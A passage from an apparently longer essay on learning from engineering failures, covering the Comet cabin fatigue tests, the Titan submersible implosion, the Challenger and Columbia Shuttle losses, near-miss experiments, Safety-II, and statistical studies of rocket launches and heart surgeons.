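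| Cabin | Highest pressure before it failed (working pressure = 1) | Pressurisations | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | about 18,000 | cracked at a window corner |
| G-ALYU ("Yoke Uncle") | 1⅓ | about 3,060 | burst in a water tank |
| G-ALYP ("Yoke Peter") | 1⅓ | 1,290 | burst in flight near Elba |
| G-ALYY ("Yoke Yoke") | 1⅓ | 900 | lost near Naples, cause not proved |

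### The first loss and the return to service

On 10 January 1954, the Comet Yoke Peter broke up at about 27,000 feet while flying from Rome to London and fell into the sea near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Two months earlier, after a door repair, its cabin had passed a proving test at 11 pounds per square inch, a third more than its working pressure. The test showed that the cabin could hold that pressure on the day, but not how many more flights it would last.

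BOAC stopped its Comet services at once. A committee under Charles Abell, the airline's deputy operations director for engineering, then tried to think of everything that could have destroyed the aircraft, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faults in the controls, fire, fatigue in the wing, and the loss of a window panel. The committee thought fire the most likely cause. It also had steel plate fitted around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke loose, although no blade on engines of this type had ever failed. It did not suspect the cabin structure. Gusts load a wing far more often than pressurisation loads a cabin, and de Havilland's designers still believed that their test had removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life.

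Lord Brabazon, chairman of the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, acknowledged that nobody had found a cause, but recommended that the Comets return to normal use, and they began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April, Yoke Yoke, whose cabin had passed the same proving test in February, was lost near Naples with 21 people on board.

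The court blamed nobody for the decision. Airlines did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. This is a fair defence of the people involved, but their method could only protect against causes that somebody had imagined. They seem to have been reassured by the length of their list of dangers that it was complete. To learn the cause, they would also have had to wait much longer than a few weeks. The front of Yoke Peter's cabin did not reach the investigators until 15 April, and the decisive evidence came in the summer.

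### Finding the crack

After the second loss, the government asked Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate both. Within days he ordered a fatigue test of a complete cabin. The cabin had drawn attention because both aircraft had failed near the top of their climb, after a similar time in the air, and because the second was lost despite the modifications made since January, which seemed to rule out many other explanations.

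#### The water tank

Hall's engineers used Yoke Uncle, which had made 1,230 pressurised flights with BOAC. They put its cabin in a tank, filled both with water so that the weight would not strain the structure, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. If they had used air, a burst would have been as powerful as a 500-pound bomb and would probably have destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would only split, and they could repair it and continue testing.

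According to newsreel notes published by Learning on Screen, the tank was 112 feet long and held 200,000 gallons. Jacks flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and each five-minute cycle simulated a three-hour flight. About every 1,000 cycles, the engineers also raised the pressure to 11 pounds per square inch.

Testing began in early June. After another 1,830 cycles, which brought the total to 3,060, the cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window during one of the higher-pressure tests. Algae in the water had discoloured the edges of the crack, which showed that it had already been open for several cycles. The tank did not reproduce the vibration of real flight, and Percy Walker, head of the structures department, suggested that 3,060 cycles there might equal about 2,500 flights.

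The engineers then fixed strain gauges, which measure small changes in length, near the windows. Their estimate of 43,000 pounds per square inch came from these gauges. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin, and a fatigue crack starts where the stress is highest.

#### The wreckage

Yoke Uncle's failure showed that fatigue could make a Comet cabin fail early, but Hall needed Yoke Peter's wreckage to determine whether its cabin had failed the same way. The Royal Navy had been searching for the wreckage off Elba since January, at depths of 70 to 100 fathoms, in the first such search to use underwater television cameras. By the end of August it had recovered about 70% of the aircraft by weight.

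Hall's team built wooden models of the Comet that would break apart where they thought the cabin had failed, and released them from a kite balloon. The way the pieces fell matched the damage to the wreckage. The investigators reasoned that bits of the cabin blown off when it burst would have landed further back along the flight path, so they extended the search in that direction. On 12 August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows that covered the aerials of a radio direction finder.

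Paint and scratches on the wings showed that the cabin had burst first. Pieces of the cabin had made these marks, and the pattern made sense only if the wings were still whole at the time. The investigators used the torn metal to trace the first fracture to the aerial windows in the roof. They found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near one corner of the rear window, and the court thought the break had probably started there.

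Investigators could not be certain where the fracture began. It also ran through a small crack at the opposite corner, which workers had accidentally made while building the aircraft and had tried to stop by drilling a hole at its end. A. J. Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the court that it was hardly worth looking for the exact flaw that had started the failure. Stress was so high around all these openings that a slight flaw in any of them might have been enough to start a fracture, and the remedy was to reduce the stress everywhere.

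#### The remaining doubt

Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, was not entirely convinced that fatigue was the cause. He argued that if 3,060 flights was an average life, two aircraft were unlikely to fail at about 1,000. Walker replied that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights differ by a factor of only 3.4, well within the normal scatter, a factor of nine. No one can tell from one test whether the specimen was typical, so Yoke Uncle may have been stronger than most. Tye could suggest no other cause, and he accepted that fatigue was the most probable if investigators had eliminated the rest.

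The wreckage strongly supports this explanation for the Elba accident. Yoke Yoke lay more than 500 fathoms down, too deep to salvage. Hansard (1955) records that the minister told Parliament in February that the court could not give a definite answer about that accident. The court thought it at least possible that the cause was the same.

### What designers changed

De Havilland promised to use thicker skin and redesign the windows, and the Comet returned to airline service four years later as the Comet 4. The Air Registration Board decided that manufacturers should provide at least two airframes of certain new aircraft types, one for strength tests and the other for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, British rules from July 1956 required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

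Designers also changed what they assumed about cracks. They had designed the Comet to be safe for a fixed life, after which airlines would replace or repair worn parts. Boeing designed its 707 to be "fail-safe", so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load and stop the crack from spreading. Modern rules combine the two ideas in "damage tolerance", which requires the structure to remain safe with certain damage until the next scheduled inspection. An airline that follows these rules relies on inspections rather than on the number of successful flights.

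Engineers still had more to learn about fatigue in aircraft after the Comet. The FAA's timeline of its fatigue requirements starts with the Comet in 1954 and continues with accidents to a Dan-Air aircraft in 1977 and an Aloha Airlines aircraft in 1988.

### Titan

OceanGate, an American company run by Stockton Rush, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023, on its 88th dive, Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,300 metres, killing Rush and four others. The U.S. Coast Guard released its final report in August 2025 with *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) followed in October with its own, *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

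Titan had made 13 successful dives to the Titanic in the two years before its loss, as the BBC reported. Those dives would have been weak evidence of safety even if its hull had not been wearing out. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 13 safe dives are compatible with a risk of up to 21% on each dive.

The wall of Titan's hull was made of many layers of carbon fibre bonded together, which can separate in a process called delamination. The sea presses a submersible's hull inwards and can make the wall buckle. The wall's resistance to buckling rises roughly with the cube of its thickness. If it split cleanly into two equal layers that could slide over each other, each would have an eighth of the original resistance, and the two together would have a quarter. A hull can therefore lose much of its strength without losing any material, though Titan's damage may not have been so neat.

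#### The missing test

OceanGate never properly tested the hull to find its strength, according to The Scuba News' *NTSB Report Confirms Progressive Hull Damage and Engineering Failures in Titan Implosion* (2025). It therefore did not know the hull's margin of safety when Titan was new, or how much of that margin was left after each dive. De Havilland had at least tried to measure the life of the Comet's cabin, although its fatigue test produced a false result.

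The NTSB concluded that OceanGate's engineering process was inadequate and had produced a hull that "contained multiple anomalies" and was neither strong nor durable enough (quoted in ABC News, *NTSB blames OceanGate's 'inadequate engineering process' for Titan implosion in final report*, 2025).

#### Dive 80

Instead, OceanGate relied on monitoring the hull while people were inside it, using acoustic sensors to detect sounds of damage and strain gauges to measure how far the hull deformed. In 2022, as Titan surfaced at the end of dive 80, those on board heard a loud bang. Rush decided that Titan had probably shifted in its frame. According to the Coast Guard's report, quoted in *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely Preventable*, he reached this view "despite the significant inspection limitations" and ruled that no further investigation was necessary before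 the next dive.

OceanGate could have checked his explanation against its own data. An unchanged hull should deform by about the same amount each time it reaches the same depth, so if only the frame had moved, the readings on later dives should have matched the earlier ones. But an NTSB official testified that the hull's strain response changed on the dives after the bang, radio station WOKV reported. The NTSB concluded that the hull had delaminated after dive 80 and deteriorated further after dive 82, according to FOX 13 News' *NTSB releases final report on Titan submersible implosion*.

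Titan made seven more dives before the one that destroyed it, according to Popular Science's *OceanGate’s ‘Titan’ went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*. Anyone who accepted Rush's explanation could have taken each safe return as confirmation, but a damaged hull that still had some strength would also have returned. In her study of the Space Shuttle, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known anomaly the normalization of deviance. Rush, however, had dismissed the bang before any later dive could support his explanation.

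Changes in temperature also damaged Titan's hull while OceanGate stored it outdoors through a Canadian winter, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Coast Guard's findings. The company did no preventive maintenance before the fatal expedition. It had never called off a dive because of an alert from the monitoring system.

The inquiries could not identify exactly where Titan's hull gave way. According to The Maritime Executive, the Coast Guard's engineers thought the failure probably began in either the glued joint at the forward dome or the carbon fibre near it. As with the Comet's windows, where the failure began matters less than the condition of the whole structure.

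### Two warnings

After the crash off Elba, the Comet's engineers knew that something was badly wrong. The aircraft stopped flying for ten weeks while they inspected and modified it, but an earlier test had led them to look in the wrong places. They had no instrument readings from the cabin, and most of the evidence was still on the sea bed.

OceanGate had a warning before anyone died, and it had recorded measurements that pointed to the damaged part. It too started with a wrong diagnosis, since Rush blamed the frame, but those measurements could have corrected him. The Coast Guard called the failure to analyse them properly "a grave oversight, due to negligence". Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, wrote in *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025) that the company did not understand the data it was collecting. Fatimah reported in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (2025)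 that the NTSB found OceanGate did not know Titan was damaged. Sensors could therefore have saved Titan only if someone had decided in advance which reading would stop the next dive.

The Coast Guard's investigators described a "toxic workplace environment" at OceanGate, which fired senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage others from raising concerns. De Havilland, by contrast, worked openly with the airline and the authorities, but this did not prevent the Naples accident because the outside experts shared the company's belief about cabins. Independent reviewers are most useful when they have their own evidence, as Hall's engineers did after testing a different cabin.

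Engineers also learned more from the Comet losses than from Titan's. Few engineers before 1954 knew that a cabin could pass a test at twice its working pressure and still be at risk of fatigue after about 1,000 flights. Engineers learned this from the Comet's failures, as Petroski's argument would predict. The BBC noted that carbon fibre was already known by 2023 to be unreliable under pressure and liable to delaminate. Titan's loss confirmed a danger that specialists understood, and many of the inquiries' recommendations concerned oversight. The NTSB criticised both the voluntary guidance and the American regulations for pressure vessels that carry people, and addressed all four of its new recommendations to the Coast Guard.

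## The Space Shuttle: how safe returns were read as evidence

Unlike Stockton Rush, who explained away the bang on Titan without investigating it, NASA and its contractor inspected the seals of the Space Shuttle's boosters after almost every flight. They discussed the damage in formal reviews and wrote down their reasons for flying again. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

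### The O-ring joint

Two solid-fuel rockets, the boosters, helped to lift the Shuttle off the ground. The company Morton Thiokol made them in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site. The rim of each segment fitted into a groove in the one below, and engineers called these connections field joints. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint. The primary ring had to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, explained how the joint should have sealed:

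1. Putty on the inner side kept the burning gas away from the rubber.
2. At ignition, the gas pushed on the putty, which compressed the air behind it.
3. The air forced the primary ring into the gap between the two steel parts and closed it.

The ring had to move within a fraction of a second, because the rising pressure also bent the steel and widened the gap. But cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with a metal plate that was moving away from it. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

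Thiokol had based the joint on that of the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. Petroski warned against this kind of borrowing, and the two joints differed in important ways. In the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together, so the single O-ring was not supposed to bear the full pressure of the gas. The Shuttle's joint relied on an O-ring to bear that pressure. It also had a longer rim, to make room for a second ring, which made the rim bend more easily. In 1982, Thiokol cited the Titan's history as a reason to keep its own design. Two years later, an engineer at another booster contractor noted that the Titan had flown over a thousand of these joints without a failure, but he thought the Shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

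The first warning came in 1977 from a successful test. Thiokol filled a motor case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor, and the steel held. But instruments showed that the gap at the joint opened under pressure, although the designers had calculated that it would close. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure".

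### How erosion became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion they ever found on a primary ring in a field joint. According to the Commission's history of the joint, nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight.

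Two joints were damaged on the flight of February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and they had shown in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA approved the next flight based on this 5% margin. In a later test, a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, could then compare that figure with the 0.053 inches of erosion seen in flight and describe the margin as a factor of two and a half.

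In January 1985 a Shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the primary O-rings of two field joints, and heat reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told NASA that cold had made this more likely and that the next flight could show the same behaviour, which it called "not desirable" but "acceptable". Marshall's managers cut Thiokol's 18-page analysis to one page for the top-level review and left out temperature. They listed redundancy as one reason for accepting the risk, although Marshall had formally recognised in December 1982 that the secondary O-ring might not work as a backup.

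A few months later, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from the April 1985 flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. At a hearing, the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the same analysis was also suspect for the field joints. Mulloy answered that the leak check had missed a faulty ring because its pressure was too low, and that NASA had since raised the pressure.

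Both organisations knew that this remedy had a drawback. The leak check, which made engineers more confident in each seal, pumped air between the two rings, and at high pressure the air blew holes in the putty. Burning gas could then shoot through these holes and strike the primary ring. With checks at 50 pounds per square inch, 12% of flights had damaged nozzle rings, and with checks at 200 pounds, 88% did.

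In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the erosion problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, a clerical entry recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the final review.

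#### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), she argued that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and had reached that belief by following the organisation's own procedures. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

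The history of the joint supports much of this. NASA did not hide the erosion from its reviewers. For each new kind of damage, it made a calculation, set a limit and signed off. Managers then added the accepted damage to the "experience base" they used to judge the next flight, and after that they treated only worse damage as new information. But some engineers never accepted the joint. Ray objected from 1977. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his management in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October, his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!"

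Even Boisjoly did not ask NASA to stop flying altogether. He testified that he had accepted continued flights under normal conditions because, in tests, the second ring had kept contact for the first 170 milliseconds. Vaughan's account therefore partly fits him. Like the managers, he accepted the known damage, but he thought that cold would take the joint outside the conditions in which he had accepted it.

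### What 24 safe flights could show

Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight. By the rule of three, the 24 flights before it without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. Nobody at NASA believed the risk was that high. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

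The 24 safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those flights. Once the 25th flight was lost, the full record was nearly 800 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'.

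Feynman looked for better evidence than the Shuttle's own short record. NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that special care might improve this to slightly better than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no people, and that for a vehicle with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Will Willoughby, once NASA's head of reliability, said that "statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

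Feynman made a similar estimate for the Shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. A mission used an engine for about 500 seconds, so he put the risk at about 1 in 500 per engine on each mission. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and the manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA's management again said 1 in 100,000.

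Feynman objected most strongly to how officials described the O-rings' margin. They said that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge that carries its expected load while a crack runs a third of the way through a beam. The bridge was designed not to crack, so it has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The gas in the boosters was also doing something that nobody had predicted, and without understanding it, nobody could rule out that the next erosion would be three times as deep. The formula for predicting erosion was unreliable, because some of the measurements used to fit it were twice as high as its predictions.

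Feynman found the same drift in the main engines. NASA's rule at first was to certify an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit became the running time at which inspectors had first seen a crack. Finally, some people argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. Since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, this argument treated cracks as a maintenance problem instead of a flight safety problem. He conceded that the argument "may in fact be true", but asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

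### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted freezing weather for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a Shuttle had flown. This was a sound use of a failure-free record, because none of the 24 earlier flights had tested the joint below 53°F, let alone at 31°F.

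The discussion then turned to whether temperature had affected the earlier damage. Someone objected that soot had also got past a primary ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had inspected the parts, answered that the soot from the cold flight was much more extensive and as black as coal. When asked to put numbers on his concern, he said he could not. Boisjoly testified to the Commission that George Hardy, a Marshall official, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

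Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company changed its recommendation. Lund later explained that he was used to proving to NASA that a motor was ready to fly, but that night he was trying to prove that it would not work, and he could not. The Commission noted that nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference.

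#### The flights left off the chart

A chart used that night plotted only the seven flights on which field-joint rings had suffered heat damage. Four had launched at 53 to 63°F and three at 70 to 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings, and the warmest had the second most. The points formed a rough U, and participants concluded that temperature made no difference. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights contained no information about the effect of temperature.

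| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damaged field-joint rings | Flights without | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

Including the undamaged flights makes the link between cold and damage clear. The Commission gave the second row as three flights out of twenty, but the boosters from one of those twenty were lost at sea before anyone could inspect them. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250.

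NASA had also raised the pressure of the leak check over the years, and all four cold flights came after the final increase for field joints, so the higher pressure might explain the damage. But the effect of temperature remains among the 15 flights with the same, highest field-joint pressure. All four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the eleven warmer ones. Which joints are counted makes a bigger difference. If damage to nozzle rings is included, ten of the nineteen warmer flights had some damage, and the contrast with the cold flights is much weaker.

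In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the full record to calculate the risk of a catastrophic failure. They used logistic regression to estimate the probability of damage at each temperature, and combined it with estimates of how likely damage was to end in disaster. They calculated that the chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint was at least 13% at 31°F, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to their paper as teaching material.

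The first figure is an extrapolation, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The bench tests give a reason to trust its direction, if not its exact size. There was also evidence against an effect of cold, because Thiokol had fired three test motors on the ground at 40 to 49°F without damaging an O-ring. But those motors lay on their sides, and the Commission found that nobody had required test motors to match the flight configuration. To judge the effect of cold, the engineers needed successes as well as failures, and the successes had to come from joints in the same conditions as those on the launch pad.

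A 13% risk also means that Challenger was likely to return safely. If it had, managers could have cited a safe flight at 31°F against the engineers' warning. Feynman similarly told Boisjoly at a hearing that he could not have proved the seals would fail in the cold, since five of the six field joints held.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring, a steel lip to stop the gap from opening, and heaters to keep the rubber warm. No booster joint destroyed another Shuttle in the remaining 110 flights, so the engineering lesson lasted. But Boisjoly, in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, wrote after the accident that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol had adequately re-examined its approach to risk.

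On 1 February 2003, after 87 safe flights since Challenger, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing from inside.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that foam had fallen off the Shuttle's external tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the Shuttle, and engineers at first treated the strikes as a danger. But each time the Shuttle came home with damaged heat-shield tiles, technicians repaired them, and managers gradually came to see foam strikes as a maintenance issue between flights. Feynman had described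 the same change in attitude toward cracked turbine blades. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. Managers kept flying and let the deadline for an analysis slip until after Columbia's mission.

In 1988, astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were already worried about the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell recalls in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) that she learned of their concern when NASA offered her a chance to study parts of the Shuttle that year.

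While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The board observed that the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. It concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan helped the board draw the comparison between the two accidents.

The board also had engineers fire a block of foam at a real wing panel at about the speed of the impact, a test NASA had not run in 22 years of foam strikes. The foam punched a hole roughly 16 inches across. Many people at NASA had found it hard to believe that something so light could break the panel. More than a hundred safe returns did not settle whether it could, because no piece that large had hit a wing edge on any of those flights.

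The Shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about one loss per 68 flights. The engineers Feynman consulted had slightly underestimated the risk, while the managers had underestimated it by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Near misses that look like successes

At NASA, deadlines, budgets and chains of command all favoured flying. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University ran experiments to test whether people would misread near misses without those pressures, and published them in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

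In the first study, participants read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft and rated his performance. His decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in the third had a problem that would have ruined it without good luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. The pattern was the same among NASA employees and contractors as among students.

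This shows that people judge a manager by the outcome, but those people might still have learned that the spacecraft was in danger. Dillon and Tinsley therefore ran a second set of studies, in which participants controlled an imaginary rover on Mars and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm was likely. Participants who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those who had no such information.

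Feeling safer after a near miss could be rational, since coming through a storm safely is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than they seem. Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well. People who heard about the near misses felt safer but did not necessarily give a lower probability of failure. If that is right, giving managers better statistics might not be enough, because NASA's managers could have known the correct figure and still felt reassured by each landing.

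Experiments with imaginary rovers cannot show how large the effect is among people responsible for a real crew. The effect also depends on how people see the event. In later experiments, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that a near miss made people more cautious when its details drew attention to how close the disaster had been. An eroded O-ring can be described as a seal that held or as a seal that gas had begun to burn through. Thiokol's charts compared actual erosion with tolerable erosion, which encouraged the first view.

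### Studying what goes right

The missing flights on the chart also support a broader criticism of learning from failure. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, calls the traditional approach Safety-I. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators study accidents to find causes to remove. In a 2015 white paper with Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite, he proposed Safety-II, which aims to have as many things as possible go right and studies how people achieve this.

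Hollnagel argues that if an activity fails once in 10,000 times, investigators examine the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. He also argues that success and failure usually have the same origins. Written procedures never quite fit the situation, so nurses, pilots and technicians constantly adjust what they do. These adjustments are usually why the work succeeds, but occasionally they combine to cause an accident. Studying only the accidents is the same error as plotting only the damaged O-rings. An investigator who sees a shortcut only after an accident will call it the cause, without knowing that people take it safely every day.

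Nancy Leveson, a system safety engineer at MIT, replied in a 2020 paper that Safety-I is a caricature. She argued that engineers in aviation and defence have spent decades identifying hazards in advance and designing them out, rather than simply waiting for accidents. Dominic Cooper, a safety psychologist, complained in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) that there was little evidence that Safety-II reduces accidents.

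Before 1986, anyone studying NASA's successes would have found 24 Shuttle flights, including the one on which a primary seal never worked. Technicians and managers were adjusting to imperfect conditions, and those adjustments kept the Shuttle flying. An observer could see that some of these flights had gone wrong only by comparing them with what the designers intended, as Feynman did with his cracked bridge. System-safety engineers make a similar comparison when they look for hazards. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) defines hazards as conditions that can lead to a loss that has not yet happened. By that definition, hot gas on an O-ring in November 1981 was a hazard even though the Shuttle returned safely.

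## Rocket launches, surgery and quizzes: is more learned from failure?

Historians of engineering mostly study cases in which engineers changed their methods after something went badly wrong. Those cases show that people can learn from failure, but not how often they do, or whether they would have learned as much from a success. To measure this, researchers need an activity that people repeat many times, with a clear record of which attempts failed.

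### Orbital launches

Rocket launches suit this purpose because failures are fairly common and very hard to hide. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Vinit Desai of the University of Colorado Denver studied launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, their data covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004. About one in eleven (426) failed.

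Comparing organisations that have failed with those that have not would be misleading, because those that have failed are mostly the experienced ones and might do better for that reason alone. If one launch in eleven fails, an organisation with 25 launches has only a 9% chance of a clean record. To distinguish the effect of failure from that of experience, Madsen and Desai counted each organisation's earlier successes and failures separately. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each count was related to the chance that the next launch would fail.

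The researchers concluded that failures improved later results more than successes did. They found little "significant organizational learning from success", according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), though they said such learning might occur in other industries.

Their model also estimated how fast the value of old experience fades. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had gained from a failure, but only 34% of what they had gained from a success. If those rates stayed constant, half of the knowledge from a failure would remain after about six years, and half of that from a success after about eight months. Madsen and Desai measured knowledge by the statistical influence of past launches on later ones, and did not test what the engineers remembered.

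Madsen and Desai suggested that organisations learn more from failure because it makes them search for a cause, write down what they find and decide who is responsible. Desai gave the example of foam strikes on the Shuttle, which NASA investigated thoroughly only after the loss of Columbia. Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned more from larger failures, and little from small ones or near misses. Desai thought organisations should study small failures before a large one happened, but did not advise seeking failures out.

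If this explanation is right, organisations learn more from failures mainly because they investigate them more thoroughly. An organisation that investigated its successes as thoroughly might learn a lot from them too, as NASA's engineers did when they measured how much load a fuel tank could take.

### Heart surgeons

An organisation can improve after a failure even if the person most directly involved does not. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) examined individuals, using the records of 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were taking up a new kind of bypass operation. In this operation, developed in the late 1990s, the surgeon works on the heart while it beats, rather than stopping it and restarting it afterwards as in a conventional bypass.

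The study covered 6,516 of these operations between October 1999 and September 2009. KC and his co-authors classed an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3% of cases. For each operation, they counted the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of the other surgeons at the same hospital. They allowed for the patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

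| One more earlier operation in which | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| the surgeon's own patient died | +19% |
| the surgeon's own patient survived | −0.7% |
| a colleague's patient died | −3.5% |
| a colleague's patient survived | no detectable change |

Surgeons seemed to learn from their own successes and their colleagues' failures, but they did worse after their own failures. A surgeon would need about 24 survivals to offset the effect of one death on their performance, but survivals outnumbered deaths by about 32 to one, so surgeons still improved with experience overall.

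KC and his co-authors explained this with attribution theory, a psychological theory of how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's failures on lack of skill or effort. A surgeon who blames a patient's death on bad luck has no reason to change anything. The same surgeon may look closely at the death of a colleague's patient to avoid making the same mistake.

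The data show which patients died or survived but not what surgeons thought about those outcomes, so they cannot confirm this explanation. A surgeon whose skill was declining, or who had begun to take sicker patients, would also have deaths both before and after any given operation. KC and his co-authors found no link between a surgeon's earlier failures and the measured risk of later patients, but acknowledged that unmeasured risks might have changed over time.

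The study also found that a surgeon's earlier successes reduced the harm associated with failures. It estimated that another death stops predicting worse results once a surgeon has about 276 successes, and predicts better results after that. The average surgeon in the sample did only 92 of these operations in ten years.

The launch study and the surgery study can both be right. A patient's death may make the surgeon perform worse but help the rest of the hospital improve, and a launch organisation likewise includes many people who had no part in a particular failure. KC and his co-authors speculated that launch organisations might have learned because they replaced the managers responsible.

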